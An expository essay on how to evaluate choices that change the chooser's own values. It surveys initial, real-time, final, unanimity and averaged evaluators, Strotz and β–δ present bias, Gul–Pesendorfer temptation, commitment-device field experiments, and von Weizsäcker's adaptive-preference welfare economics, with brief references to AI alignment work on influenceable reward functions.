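# Judging a Future in Which the Agent's Own Choices Change Its Values

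## The question and the candidate evaluators

Some choices change what the chooser wants. A recruit who trains for the police may come to value conformity, new parents find that their child matters more to them than their friends, and a smoker develops a craving. Economists call preferences *endogenous* when they depend in this way on the agent's own past choices or circumstances. Endogenous preferences make it hard to judge whether such a choice was good, because the person may rank the results differently before and after it, and the judge has to choose which ranking to use. This problem arises in the economics of saving and addiction, in philosophical work on prudence, and more recently in research on artificial agents, which may be able to alter their own goals or those of the people they serve. In each field, theorists need an *evaluator*, which is a set of preferences or a standard,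 not necessarily the acting self's, for ranking a whole course of events.

### Preference, utility and welfare

A person prefers tea to coffee if she wants the tea more. Her preferences put all the options in order if they meet two conditions. She must be able to compare any two options, either preferring one or ranking them equally, and if she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, she must also prefer tea to milk. A utility function represents that order by assigning each option a number, with higher numbers for options she ranks higher.

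Order alone will not tell her whether to carry an umbrella. For that she must weigh how much she dislikes getting wet against how likely it is to rain, so decision theorists use utilities that also record the strength of a desire. In the standard theory the value of an act *a* is

V(*a*) = Σ P(*s* given *a*) × U(*a*, *s*),

the sum running over the possible states of the world *s*. Each outcome's utility counts in proportion to how probable the agent thinks that state is if she performs the act.

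*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes the usual way of measuring such strengths. We give the person's worst outcome any number and her best outcome any higher number. To place something in between, we find the gamble between best and worst that she considers exactly as good as having that thing for certain. If the gamble offers a 70% chance of the best outcome, the thing sits 70% of the way up her scale. Because the two end numbers were arbitrary, the scale has no natural zero or unit. The same is true of Celsius and Fahrenheit, so 20°C is twice 10°C, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit, 68°F and 50°F, don't have that ratio. For one person with settled tastes, this arbitrariness is only a technicality.

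Welfare is how well a person's life goes for her. Economists seldom try to measure it directly. They count her as better off when she gets something she ranks higher, so they don't have to tell her what is good for her. This convention is disputable, since a person may rank highest a sacrifice that does her no good, but it is very useful in practice. As long as her ranking stays fixed while her circumstances change, economists can judge every alternative by the same standard. When preferences are endogenous, her circumstances also change the ranking used to judge them. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, the economist von Weizsäcker (2013) asks whether welfare economics is then possible, and answers yes, on one condition about how tastes adapt. He says traditional welfare economics avoids the question by assuming that the economic environment doesn't influence preferences.

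### What counts as a change of values

A change in beliefs can look like a change in values. Someone who puts her umbrella back after hearing the forecast still wants to stay dry as much as before. The forecast has changed the probabilities in the formula but not the utilities.

What a person enjoys can also change while his values stay the same. In one of Pettigrew's cases, a friend offers on Monday to deliver a tub of ice cream on Friday. The recipient likes lemon sorbet at the start of the week and dark chocolate at the end. He should clearly order the chocolate, even though on Monday he would rather eat the lemon, because he values the pleasure of eating all week and only the flavour that gives it changes. Pettigrew's brother, who loathed broccoli, once refused to learn to like it because he would then end up eating it, and he hated it. The joke works because he treats a change in what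 will please him as a threat to something he values.

Time inconsistency is different again. A plan is time-inconsistent if the agent prefers it now but will prefer something else when the time comes to carry it out. The usual cause is present bias, an extra weight on whatever is immediate. Someone resolves on Monday to start a diet on Friday, but on Friday would rather start on Saturday. Her view of food and health may be the same on both days, but on Friday the extra weight falls on Friday instead of Monday.

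Fernando, another of Pettigrew's characters, can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities once he retires. He would like to sign, but he knows that by then he will prefer to leave the money to his children. This is a real change of values. He will care about different things, rather than having learned a new fact about charities or given in to a momentary temptation.

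Some theorists doubt that such changes ever happen. In 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker tried to explain even addiction and the power of advertising by changes in people's situations, while their tastes stayed stable. One could extend this approach to Fernando by supposing that he has always valued getting whatever he prefers at the time. But his preferences still change, and the theorist still has to decide which of them count.

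### Stay or change

A small example shows why the answer matters. An agent has three periods ahead of her and two options. If she chooses *Stay*, she keeps her present values, A, throughout. If she chooses *Change*, she enters a way of life that replaces A with new values, B, after the first period. By A, each period of Stay is worth 5 and each period of Change is worth 1. By B, each period of Stay is worth 2 and each period of Change is worth 8. We assume for now that the A and B numbers are on the same scale.

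**Initial evaluation** ranks the whole future by the preferences the agent has when she chooses. Under Values A, applied to all three periods of both courses, Stay wins by 15 to 3. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what an AI system should aim at when its user's preferences can shift. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, they write this evaluation as the sum over periods *t* of R<sub>θ₀</sub>(*t*), where θ₀ is the person's state of mind at the start and R<sub>θ₀</sub> is the rating that goes with it. On this view, an agent gains nothing merely by becoming easier to please. The drawback is *lock-in*, in which she goes on serving whatever she valued at the start, including things she would have done well to outgrow.

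One argument for initial evaluation is that a person's present preferences already include whatever concern she has for her later ones. Pettigrew concedes this if utilities merely summarise a person's preferences. But if they describe real states of mind, he replies, what she values at a given time (her *local* utilities) differs from the utilities she ought to decide by. How the local utilities of different times should affect the decision remains open. The reply seems sound, though it does not show that her present values deserve less than full weight.

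**Real-time evaluation** rates each period by the preferences the agent has in that period, then sums the ratings. In the notation of Carroll and colleagues, it replaces θ₀ with θ<sub>*t*</sub>. Stay's score remains 15, but Change's becomes 1 + 8 + 8 = 17. The rule is attractive because the person who lives through a moment is the one who judges it, and it gives the right answer in the ice cream case. Pettigrew offers two cases against it. Chinara longs to have written a novel, sees little value in half-written ones, and expects the longing to fade once the book exists. She will never have what she wants at the time she wants it, so real-time evaluation counts against writing, yet nobody would call her irrational for starting. Aneri must choose between conservation work, which suits her present values, and the police, which would give her new values and satisfy them very slightly better.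 Real-time evaluation favors the police however large the upheaval and however small the gain, just as it favors changing values for two points in the three-period example. Pettigrew wonders what it would mean to value something if one were willing to abandon it on those terms.

**Final evaluation** uses the agent's preferences at the end to rate everything, including what came before. Change scores 24, since the first period, which she disliked while living it, now also counts for 8. The case for final evaluation is that people refine their wants over time and judge best in retrospect. But the preferences produced by a thorough indoctrination would endorse it too. Final evaluation can also favor whichever option the agent didn't choose. Pettigrew's Cheragh knows that writing her novel would raise her literary standards until the novel fell short of them, so she will regret her choice whether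 or not she writes it.

**Unanimity** applies the economist's Pareto criterion to the selves of one person. One course is better than another only if no self ranks it lower and at least one ranks it higher. Bhattacharya and Lakdawalla (2004), in *Time-Inconsistency and Welfare*, call a policy that passes this test "Pareto self-improving". They prefer this test to the "dictatorship of the present", Andrew Caplin and John Leahy's name for favouring the current self, because it favours no self and because a person could accept such a policy voluntarily. In the example, unanimity gives no ranking, because Stay leads by 15 to 3 under values A and Change leads by 24 to 6 under values B. Carroll and colleagues would call this situation *normatively ambiguous*, since no single policy is best by all the preferences the person could come to have. The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin complained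 that the criterion often gives no ranking even when nearly every self prefers one course and a single self objects. They favoured a long-run criterion, which removes the extra weight on the present from the agent's preferences. That helps with a broken diet but not with this example, since values A contain no such weight and would still rank the courses differently from values B.

An **averaged** evaluator gives each set of values a weight. With equal weights, Change wins by 13.5 to 10.5, and it still wins as long as values A get less than 60% of the weight. Pettigrew's own solution is of this kind. *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a later blog post by Pettigrew, treats the person as something like a corporate body whose members are her selves. Pettigrew's book also defends averaging, arguing that any compromise other than a weighted average is further than necessary from the utilities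 of every self. Setting the weights is much harder, and theories of weighting differ mainly in how they do it.

**Higher-order preferences** are preferences about which preferences to have. Pettigrew's Giang cares only for serious things but wishes he cared a little more for frivolous ones, so perhaps he should spend time with a friend who would make him more lighthearted. Similarly, if the agent with values A would rather have values B, she has a reason to take Change that the figures so far leave out. Pettigrew accepts this answer for Giang but doubts that it generalises, because higher-order preferences often change along with ordinary ones. Someone who is childless and content with their preferences may become a parent who is just as content with a parent's preferences. Asking which endorsement counts then raises the original question again, this time about higher-order preferences. And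 if a person's higher-order preferences conflict with her values, she could resolve the conflict by changing either, and there is no obvious reason to give the higher-order preferences priority.

The last candidate is an **outside standard**, a ranking that is correct whatever the agent thinks at any time. If there is one, the figures for A and B are at best evidence about it. Pettigrew sets out a version on which a person's values are her estimates of objective value. Her utility for an outcome is then the average of the values that rival accounts of objective value assign to it, weighted by her confidence in each account. On this view, a change of values is a case of learning, and a familiar rule about learning says that her opinion today should equal the average of the opinions she might hold tomorrow, weighted by their probabilities. Where the rule holds, her present and expected future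 evaluations agree.

Fernando breaks the rule because he knows which way his opinion will drift, but he should defer to his older self only if that self will be better informed. Someone who has just eaten magic mushrooms may know that in ten minutes she will be convinced she is floating in space, but this gives her no reason to believe it now. To tell whether Fernando's later opinion will be better informed, one must already know something about what is objectively valuable. Pettigrew rejects this approach because it needs an implausibly strong objectivism. Carroll and colleagues, who list a "privileged" reward function among their candidates, have no objection to it as long as someone can identify the right one.

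These figures concern only who judges; who acts later, and whether the agent foresees it, are separate questions. After one period of Change, the agent has values B and controls her own conduct. She would decline her old life even if it were still available, because by values B it is worth only 2 a period, compared with 8 for Change. A *naive* planner assumes that her later selves will follow her plan, while a *sophisticated* one predicts what they will do. A naive agent does not foresee values B, so she expects Change to be worth 1 a period for good. Even by real-time evaluation, she values Change at 3 in total and stays, while a sophisticated agent using the same evaluator values it at 17 and goes. Bhattacharya and Lakdawalla notice a similar gap among consumers with poor self-control. A naive consumer would refuse a sophisticated consumer's spending pattern if offered it, but could see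 at the end of her life that she was better off for having been forced to follow it.

### A common scale

So far we have assumed that the numbers for A and B share a scale. If we halve the B numbers, a period of Change is worth 4 by values B and a period of Stay is worth 1, but nothing about the agent has changed. The new numbers describe the strength of her later desires, as measured by the gamble method, exactly as well as the old ones did.

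| Evaluator | Stay | Change | Verdict | Stay, B halved | Change, B halved | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 15 | 3 | Stay | 15 | 3 | Stay |
| Real-time | 15 | 17 | Change | 15 | 9 | Stay |
| Final | 15 | 24 | Change | 15 | 12 | Stay |
| Equal average of A and B | 10.5 | 13.5 | Change | 9 | 7.5 | Stay |
| Unanimity of A and B | A: 15, B: 6 | A: 3, B: 24 | None | A: 15, B: 3 | A: 3, B: 12 | None |

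All three verdicts for Change flip. Initial evaluation and unanimity give the same verdicts as before, because they never compare a number from A with a number from B. The other three evaluators are meaningless until someone specifies how a unit of satisfaction under B compares with a unit under A.

The zero matters as well. Subtracting 4 from every original figure on the B scale makes a period of Change worth 4 and a period of Stay worth −2. Real-time and final evaluation again switch to favouring Stay, by 15 to 9 and 15 to 12. The equal average still favours Change, by 7.5 to 4.5, because values B rate both courses in that average and the subtraction lowers both totals equally. In real-time and final evaluation, values B rate only Change, so only its total falls. Pettigrew proves that a common unit is enough when the same selves rate every option, but that the theorist must also fix the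 zero when the choice affects which selves there will be. His own average counts only the selves that exist on a given course, so it needs both a common unit and a fixed zero.

One way to put different selves' values on a common scale is to set each self's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. Pettigrew objects with the example of a man who keeps imagining new horrors. Each new horror becomes the 0 on his scale and raises the value of the outcomes between it and the best, so the scale implies that his nightmares make a lemon ice cream more valuable. Another proposal, adapted from Jacob Ross's work on moral uncertainty, looks for two outcomes whose value has not changed and uses them to align the scales. Aneri prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla both before and after she joins the police, but the two flavors can't serve this purpose because a full description of either outcome includes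 her career, and the value of that has changed.

Pettigrew settles on comparing differences in strength of desire. Perhaps Aneri the officer can tell that she now values police work with chocolate ice cream more than she used to, by exactly as much as she used to prefer chocolate to vanilla. Two judgements of this kind fix both the unit and the zero, and she never has to report how intense a desire is in absolute terms. This is less demanding than the other proposals. However, the later Aneri, who remembers her old desires, is best placed to make the comparison, and the earlier Aneri has to choose. The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that before an experience as transforming as parenthood, nobody can take up the outlook of the person they will become. If that is right, the earlier Aneri may have to rely on other people who have made the same change to tell her how the old and new desires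 compare.

### Which selves are there to ask?

Unanimity has a difficulty of its own, although it seemed to avoid the earlier ones by letting each self rank the courses for itself. Bhattacharya and Lakdawalla quote the objection from a 1979 paper by the economist Goldman. If a self is identified by both its date and everything the agent has done up to that date, Goldman wrote, "Pareto comparisons under alternative histories become impossible since the set of players changes". In the example, the second-period self who has lived through a period of Change and the one who has lived through a period of Stay are different players. No choice produces both, so neither can be better off on one course than on the other. Only the first-period self exists on both courses. If she alone has a vote, Stay wins by 15 to 3, and unanimity becomes the same as initial evaluation.

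Bhattacharya and Lakdawalla avoid the problem as Goldman and others did, in effect identifying selves by date alone. They ask whether the person is at least as well off at each time of life. This works well for their smokers, because each dated self has one utility function whatever has happened, with past smoking as one of its inputs. It works less well when the choice replaces the values themselves. Looking ahead from the second period, the agent expects 10 from Stay by values A, or 16 from Change by values B, and calling her better off with the 16 still requires comparing the two scales. On the original figures, Change makes the first-period self worse off and the later selves better off, so the test doesn't rank the options. If the B numbers are halved, Change gives the second-period self 8 instead of the 10 from Stay, and the third-period self 4 instead of 5. Every dated self then does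 better under Stay, although only the units have changed.

Carroll and colleagues instead consult every state of mind the person could reach under some policy, even if she never reaches it. They let an AI system depart from doing nothing only if none of those states of mind would rate the result as worse. Values A and B then disagree whatever scale is used. If Stay counts as doing nothing, the agent stays, even though Stay does not rank higher either and a self with values B, who will now never exist, would have objected.

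## Ulysses and the planner whose later self will disagree

Ulysses, on his voyage home, wants to hear the Sirens sing and then sail on. He knows that anyone who hears them wants to stay, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) made this the philosophers' standard example of self-binding, in which a person acts now to control what he will do later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* ranks the outcomes as Ulysses sees them beforehand. His first choice is to sail past unbound, his second is to sail past in humiliating ropes, and his last is to stay on the island for good. He can't have his first choice, because once he hears the Sirens he will prefer to stay.

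Ulysses chose well by initial evaluation, and few readers have disagreed. But once he was tied to the mast and heard the Sirens, he wanted to be released, and the crew followed his earlier orders even though he no longer shared the preferences behind them.

### Why plans come apart

An ordinary saver can end up in the same position without meeting any Sirens. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagines someone with a fixed stock of goods to consume over the rest of his life. At each date τ he ranks the possible plans by

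Φ<sub>τ</sub> = ∫ λ(*t* − τ) *u*[*C*(*t*), *t*] d*t*,

where *C*(*t*) is what he consumes at date *t*, *u* is the satisfaction he gets from it, and λ is a weight that depends on how far off the date is. Some dates matter for their own sake. Strotz may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, but that belongs in *u*, which stays the same as the day approaches. The weight λ moves forward with him, so a date that was once distant eventually gets the weight he gives to the present.

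He will keep to his plan only if this shift leaves the relative weights of all future dates unchanged. Strotz proves that only weights of the form λ(*t*) = *k*<sup>*t*</sup>, which discount the future at a constant rate, meet this condition. With *k* = 0.9, the weights run 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and each year counts for nine tenths of the year before it, whenever he looks. In 1957 he will divide his goods between 1957 and 1958 exactly as he planned to in 1956. Suppose instead that the weights run 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5. In 1956 he cares equally about the next two years, but when 1957 arrives, it counts twice as much as 1958. He has learned nothing new and enjoys things just as much as he expected to, yet he will consume some of what he set aside for 1958.

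That second set of weights is the simplest form of present bias. Economists call the general version the β–δ model. *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2002) traces it to Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak in 1968. The weights are 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. The factor δ is a constant discount for each period of delay, and β, when it is below 1, further reduces the weight on every period after the present.

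Suppose an agent with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 can have 10 units of satisfaction in period 2 or 15 in period 3. In period 1 both rewards are in the future, so she values them at 5 and 7.5 and plans to wait. In period 2 the smaller reward is immediate, so she values it at 10 and the larger one at 7.5, and she takes the smaller. A device that forced her to wait would be worth 2.5 to her period-1 self and would leave her period-2 self worse off by 2.5. The gain and the loss may not cancel, because the two selves' values are not yet on a common scale.

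Unanimity does not rank the options here, because the period-2 self objects. The other evaluators mostly rank them as the period-1 self does. Real-time evaluation ranks 15 above 10, and so does the long-run criterion, which here means setting β to 1. So the case for making her wait does not depend on giving priority to the earlier self.

### Binding, foresight and resolve

Strotz offers such a person two remedies. The first is *precommitment*, in which he removes the later option or attaches a penalty to it. Strotz had his own university salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although this meant giving up interest, and he thought that Christmas savings clubs attracted customers for the same reason. He expected people to regret such arrangements at times, since they only need to bind themselves against things they will later want to do. He was puzzled that people don't precommit more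 often, and suggested that they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities and so have a reason to keep their options open. Ulysses, for example, would have wanted his hands free if the ship had caught fire.

A person can also restrict what the later self knows. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024) models an agent who gathers information first and decides later, possibly with different preferences. If she foresees the change in preferences, she may choose not to learn about some feature of the options, because her later self would use the information in a way she now dislikes.

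The second remedy is *consistent planning*, in which the planner discards every plan she predicts she will abandon and picks the best of the rest. A sophisticated planner does this when she cannot bind her later self. In the example, she knows in period 1 that, given a free choice between 10 and 15, she will take the 10, which she now values at 5. She would therefore trade that choice for a guaranteed 11 in period 3, which she now values at 5.5. A naive planner would refuse the trade because she expects to wait for the 15 and so values the free choice at 7.5. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) models both kinds of planner as artificial agents, in order to infer what people want from choices that may defeat their own plans.

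Strotz suspected that nearly everyone is born with uneven weights and that parents teach children to act as if theirs were constant. Sometimes, he thought, this training changes the child's tastes, so the old weights are no longer his true ones. In other people it changes only behaviour, and they occasionally binge because they still have the old weights. An observer who saw only the years of careful behaviour could not tell the two kinds of people apart.

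Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, compares planners using a decision tree that the economist Peter Hammond published in 1976. A man first chooses whether to take an addictive drug. If he takes it, he later chooses whether to stop before it harms him or carry on as an addict. At the outset he would most like to take the drug and then stop, and he would rather refuse it than become an addict. By the second choice he is hooked and prefers to carry on.

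The naive man takes the drug, intending to stop, and becomes an addict. The sophisticated man foresees that he would not stop, so he compares only addiction with refusal, and refuses. The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed a third way of choosing, which he called *resolute*. The resolute man takes the drug and then wants to carry on, but stops because that was his plan. Only he gets the outcome he most wanted at the start, which was to take the drug and then stop.

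Sophistication can also be wasteful by the later self's ranking as well as the earlier self's. Hammond's tree doesn't specify how the addict ranks never having started. Suppose he would rather have taken the drug and stopped than have refused it. Then both selves prefer taking the drug and stopping to refusing it, but the sophisticated man still refuses. The resolute man does better by the unanimity criterion, so there seems to be a case for resoluteness that doesn't favour his earlier self.

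Philosophers dispute whether anyone can choose this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that choosing against one's preferences to honour a plan seems to contradict the idea of a preference. If a man cares about keeping his resolutions, that concern is already among his preferences when he reaches the second branch, so acting on it does not override them. The encyclopedia also doubts that resolute choice applies to Ulysses, because McClennen and others used it chiefly to defend unusual but stable attitudes to risk, and Ulysses's attitudes change. But Lotito applies it to Hammond's addict, whose attitudes also change.

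Philosophers who think it rational to keep to an earlier plan rely on a puzzle by Gregory Kavka, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) retells. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. By the afternoon you will either have the money or not, so you will have no reason to drink. If you foresee this, you can hardly form the intention. Someone who reliably keeps to her plans can form it and gets the money. McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier conclude that a rational person follows whichever way of deliberating serves her best, even when that means drinking the toxin.

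Many philosophers find that conclusion absurd. Even if it is right, it doesn't settle Hammond's case. The drinker always prefers being rich and briefly ill to being neither, so her earlier and later selves agree about what matters. The addict, however, may come to prefer never having started to having to stop, in which case a resolution to stop serves only his earlier self.

The philosopher Michael Bratman gives a different reason for keeping to plans. He thinks a planner should consider how she will see matters when the plan is complete, and should normally avoid changes that she will then regret. This adds a third self, who looks back on the plan, and relying on her judgment is close to final evaluation. Bratman's reason works well for someone who is tempted to spend her pension contribution on a treat, since she will be sorry when she retires. It works less well when giving in also removes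 the regret. Ulysses would be glad of the ropes once he was back in Ithaca, but if he had stayed on the island for twenty contented years, he might be glad that nobody had tied him up.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie describes a form of resolve that does not require acting against one's preferences. A person treats today's choice as a test case for similar later choices, which puts her in something like a repeated prisoner's dilemma with her expected later selves. In the β–δ example, suppose the agent believes that she will do on later occasions whatever she does now. Because those occasions are distant, she values waiting on each of them at 7.5 and giving in at 5. Taking the early reward today gains her 2.5 but loses her 2.5 on every later occasion, so one later occasion leaves her indifferent and two make her wait. The method depends on her believing the prediction. If she persuades herself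 that today is an exception, she stops counting the later losses and takes the early reward of 10.

### One self, with a temptation

All of this assumes that the person's preferences change. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, offer a model in which they don't. A woman decides in the morning where to have lunch, and she has preferences over menus as well as over meals. She may prefer a restaurant that serves only a vegetarian dish to one that also serves hamburgers, even if she would order the vegetarian dish at both, because resisting a hamburger is unpleasant. The value of a menu *A* is

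U(*A*) = max<sub>*x* in *A*</sub> [*u*(*x*) + *v*(*x*)] − max<sub>*y* in *A*</sub> *v*(*y*).

Here *u* ranks meals as she would if she had no choice at lunchtime, and *v* measures how tempting each one is. She orders the meal with the highest *u* + *v*. If a more tempting meal was available, the self-control needed to resist it lowers her utility by the difference in *v* between the most tempting meal and the one she ordered.

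Suppose the vegetarian dish has *u* = 10 and *v* = 1, and the hamburger has *u* = 6 and *v* = 4. The sums *u* + *v* are 11 and 10, so she orders the vegetarian dish, and the mixed menu is worth 11 − 4 = 7, less than the 10 she would get at the vegetarian restaurant but more than the 6 she would get at a hamburger bar. If the hamburger's *v* rises to 6, she gives in and orders it, and the mixed menu is worth only 6.

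The distinctive assumption behind the formula is *set betweenness*. If she likes menu A at least as much as menu B, she likes a menu combining the two no more than A and no less than B. Someone who is never tempted would judge the combined menu by its best item and like it exactly as much as A. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that she satisfies set betweenness and standard assumptions about choice under risk if and only if the formula describes her preferences for some *u* and *v*.

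The conflict between evaluators then disappears, because one ranking of menus covers the whole day. Taking the hamburger off the menu makes her better off. Gul and Pesendorfer point out that in Strotz's model, removing an option can never be a clear gain, because the self who would have chosen it is worse off.

The β–δ model and the temptation model predict different behaviour. Gul and Pesendorfer consider a scheme that taxes the young and returns the money, without interest, when they are old. If a young worker would save something even after paying the tax, then in the β–δ model the scheme only costs her interest, because she can still spend as much as she would have chosen to. In the temptation model it can help her, because it leaves her less money to resist spending. The models also differ about investments. A β–δ agent holds either assets she can sell at any time or assets she can't,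 but not both. Real households own houses and also keep bank accounts, which fits the temptation model better.

Gul and Pesendorfer's temptation model is less successful at answering whose ranking counts. They show that when temptation is strong enough, and choices are finite in number and free of risk, their agent behaves exactly like Strotz's consistent planner. The same actions then support two verdicts on her welfare, depending on whether we call the later motive a temptation or a preference, and we can't tell from her behaviour which it is.

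If Fernando signs the pledge of his pension to charity, the formula treats leaving money to his children as a temptation. The older Fernando would reject that description of his love for them, and nothing in the formula shows that he would be wrong. Gul and Pesendorfer would answer that they judge a person's interest only by her own choices, made before temptation sets in. But someone has to decide when that is. If the woman chose her restaurant at noon, already hungry, her choice of the hamburger bar would count as her considered ranking. The model has one evaluator because it uses the ranking she has at the start. Economists who use the β–δ model make a similar choice more openly when they ask whether a cigarette tax can benefit the smoker who pays it.

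### Who buys the rope?

If people foresee their own lapses, some should be willing to give something up to prevent them. In 2002 Gul and Pesendorfer knew of only a few studies of this. In one, by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch, many students who could set their own coursework deadlines chose binding ones. Larger field experiments followed.

For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin worked with a rural bank in the Philippines to offer 710 randomly chosen present and former customers an account that locked their deposits until they reached a date or savings target they had set. The account paid no more interest than an ordinary one, so someone with consistent preferences had nothing to gain from the lock, but 202 people (28%) opened one. After a year, average savings balances had grown by 81 percentage points more among everyone offered the account than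 in the control group. Women whose earlier answers to questions about money now and later showed present bias were more likely to sign up, as the theory predicts. However, a locked account also protects savings from relatives who ask for them, so some customers may have opened one for that reason.

Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman, in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), offered smokers in the Philippines a harsher contract. Smokers who signed paid into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and the bank gave the deposits of those who failed to charity. Only 11% of those offered the contract signed it, but smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who didn't. If the offer affected only those who signed, it raised their chance of quitting by about 27 points.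 The effect persisted in a surprise test at twelve months, when no money was at stake, so the contract seems to have weakened some smokers' desire to smoke. Those who signed and failed lost their deposits and went on smoking, an outcome that neither their earlier nor their later selves had wanted.

Mariana Carrera, Heather Royer and colleagues, in *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), asked whether signing such a contract shows self-knowledge. They gave 1,248 gym members choices such as $80 with no conditions or $80 only if they visited often enough. Many members took the conditional offer, though it could never pay more than the unconditional one, and those who got it did exercise more. But about half of those who accepted a contract for more visits also accepted one that paid only if they visited less often than some limit. Hardly anyone can have a good reason to want both contracts, so some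 members probably misjudged the offers or chose carelessly.

Signing up also had little to do with how present-biased members were, or thought they were. When the experimenters gave members information that made them more aware of their inconsistency, demand for the contracts fell. A simple story about sophisticated planners would predict the opposite, but people who only partly foresee their lapses could behave this way. Suppose the agent in the β–δ example thinks her β is 0.6. She expects her period-2 self to compare 10 with 9, so she signs a contract that fines her 1.5 for taking the early reward. Her β is really 0.5, so in period 2 she compares 8.5 with 7.5, takes the reward and pays the fine. Without the contract she would have had 10. If she had known her true β, she would have seen that the fine was too small and refused to sign.

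Some people want commitment, and it helps some of them. But a person's signature is weak evidence that she understands her later self, and weaker evidence that she is entitled to overrule that later self.

### The authority of the earlier self

Sugden (2005) notes that economists who judge a person's welfare by her own preferences usually require those preferences to be coherent and to reflect her considered judgement. Ulysses's preferences on deck are coherent, and so are his preferences at the mast, but the two sets conflict with each other. If enchantment prevents reflection, the requirement of considered judgement favours the preferences he had on deck. It doesn't help with the older Fernando, who may have thought about his children for years.

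Strotz thought that letting the consumer decide had no meaning here, since a person over time is "an infinity of individuals". He compared the person to a family of brothers in which the eldest controls the income from an estate, and each year the eldest dies and the next takes over. The head of the family may want to set up an irrevocable trust while he can, but his wish gives an outsider no reason to prefer the people he favours.

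Strotz still made a practical suggestion. Mr Smith today can judge between the Mr Smith of 1960 and the Mr Smith of 1970 as well as anybody else can, so he should be free to bind both, as long as the binding starts a couple of years from now. The worrying arrangements are those that give him something at once and leave his later selves worse off. In the β–δ example, suppose the agent could have 10 in period 1 by giving up 15 in period 3. She would compare 10 with 7.5, take the deal and be willing to make it irrevocable, though by the long-run criterion she should refuse. Her choice should not be obeyed here, but the same self with the same β should be obeyed when she binds herself to wait, because she then has no immediate reward at stake.

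The economist Thomas Schelling doubted that even this kind of detachment settles the matter. His lecture *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1983) begins with a scene from an early film of *Moby Dick*. Ahab has lost his leg, and his crew hold him down while the blacksmith brings a red-hot iron to seal the wound. He begs them not to do it, and screams when they do, but afterwards he bears them no grudge. Nobody in the audience thinks they did wrong. But Ahab is no longer feeling the iron when he is grateful, and he would not yet have felt it if he had consented beforehand.

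Schelling also considered a woman who asks her obstetrician to withhold anaesthetic during the birth, whatever she says at the time. When she later asks for it, she knows more about the pain than she did when she made the first request, but she may be less able to think about anything else. Schelling saw no general way to tell whether the doctor should obey her earlier or her later request.

Courts often side with the later self. Strotz noted that they have refused to enforce many contracts in which people bind themselves for the sake of an immediate benefit, and he compared the problem to whether a people may vote itself into a dictatorship. Someone who promises herself to give up smoking can release herself from the promise, because she is the person she made it to. To bind her later self, she needs someone else to hold her to it, as Ulysses needed his crew, and that person must then decide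 whether to follow her earlier or her later wishes.

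## A consumer whose tastes follow past consumption

Ulysses expected the Sirens to change his preferences and prepared for it. Most tastes change less dramatically, as people get used to what they have. Suppose a woman in Berlin would rather live in Paris. She moves, grows used to Paris, and now prefers it to Berlin more strongly than before. Her old and new tastes both favour the move, so nobody has to choose between them. A problem arises if she instead prefers whichever city she is living in. She would then refuse to move from either city to the other, and an adviser who relied on her preferences could only tell her to stay where she was.

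Von Weizsäcker, who uses the example of Paris and Berlin, thinks economists can't be satisfied with that advice, because they have always wanted to say which reforms would make people better off. If the economy shapes the preferences they use to judge it, he writes, they are measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. But such a rod can still be useful if its user knows how its length changes, so he looked for a law describing how preferences change that would let economists keep using them to judge the economy.

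### Where demand settles

He first raised the problem in a 1971 article, which Albert and Hahnel quote at length in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*. Economists had proved that, under certain conditions, competitive markets reach an outcome in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. The proofs assume that tastes are fixed, and he asked whether they had any relevance to an economy that changes people's tastes.

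Von Weizsäcker considered a consumer who buys two goods and whose tastes depend on what she consumed in the previous period. Suppose the goods are coffee and tea, she drinks equal amounts of each, and the price of coffee then doubles. Using the figures from one of his later examples, she first cuts her coffee to about 71% of her tea. Drinking less coffee weakens her taste for it, so she cuts back further and settles at half as much coffee as tea. The choices she settles on at different prices all fit one unchanging ranking of baskets of goods. A utility function for that ranking is her *long-run utility function*, and von Weizsäcker proposed to judge her welfare by it.

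Von Weizsäcker expected the result to hold for any number of goods, but Pollak (1976), in *Habit formation and long-run utility functions*, gave a counterexample. He studied consumers whose spending on each good rises linearly with income and whose habits depend linearly on past consumption. He proved that such consumers have a long-run utility function if and only if their short-run choices come from an *additive* utility function, which is a sum of separate terms, one for each good. Roughly, the value of another cup of coffee must not depend on how much sugar the consumer has. When the condition fails, no fixed ranking fits her settled choices, because at some prices they form a cycle. At one set of prices she picks basket 1 when she could afford basket 2, at another she picks 2 when she could afford 3, and at a third she picks 3 when she could afford 1. Von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare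 Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, recalls that many theorists concluded his idea worked only for two goods, and nobody took it further.

### Improvement by small steps

When he returned to the problem, he focused on the steps by which a person moves from one basket to another. If she consumes basket *x* for long enough, her tastes settle into the preferences that *x* *induces*, which he writes as ρ(*x*). In his simplest version, the "class-room model", this takes one period, so yesterday's basket induces today's tastes.

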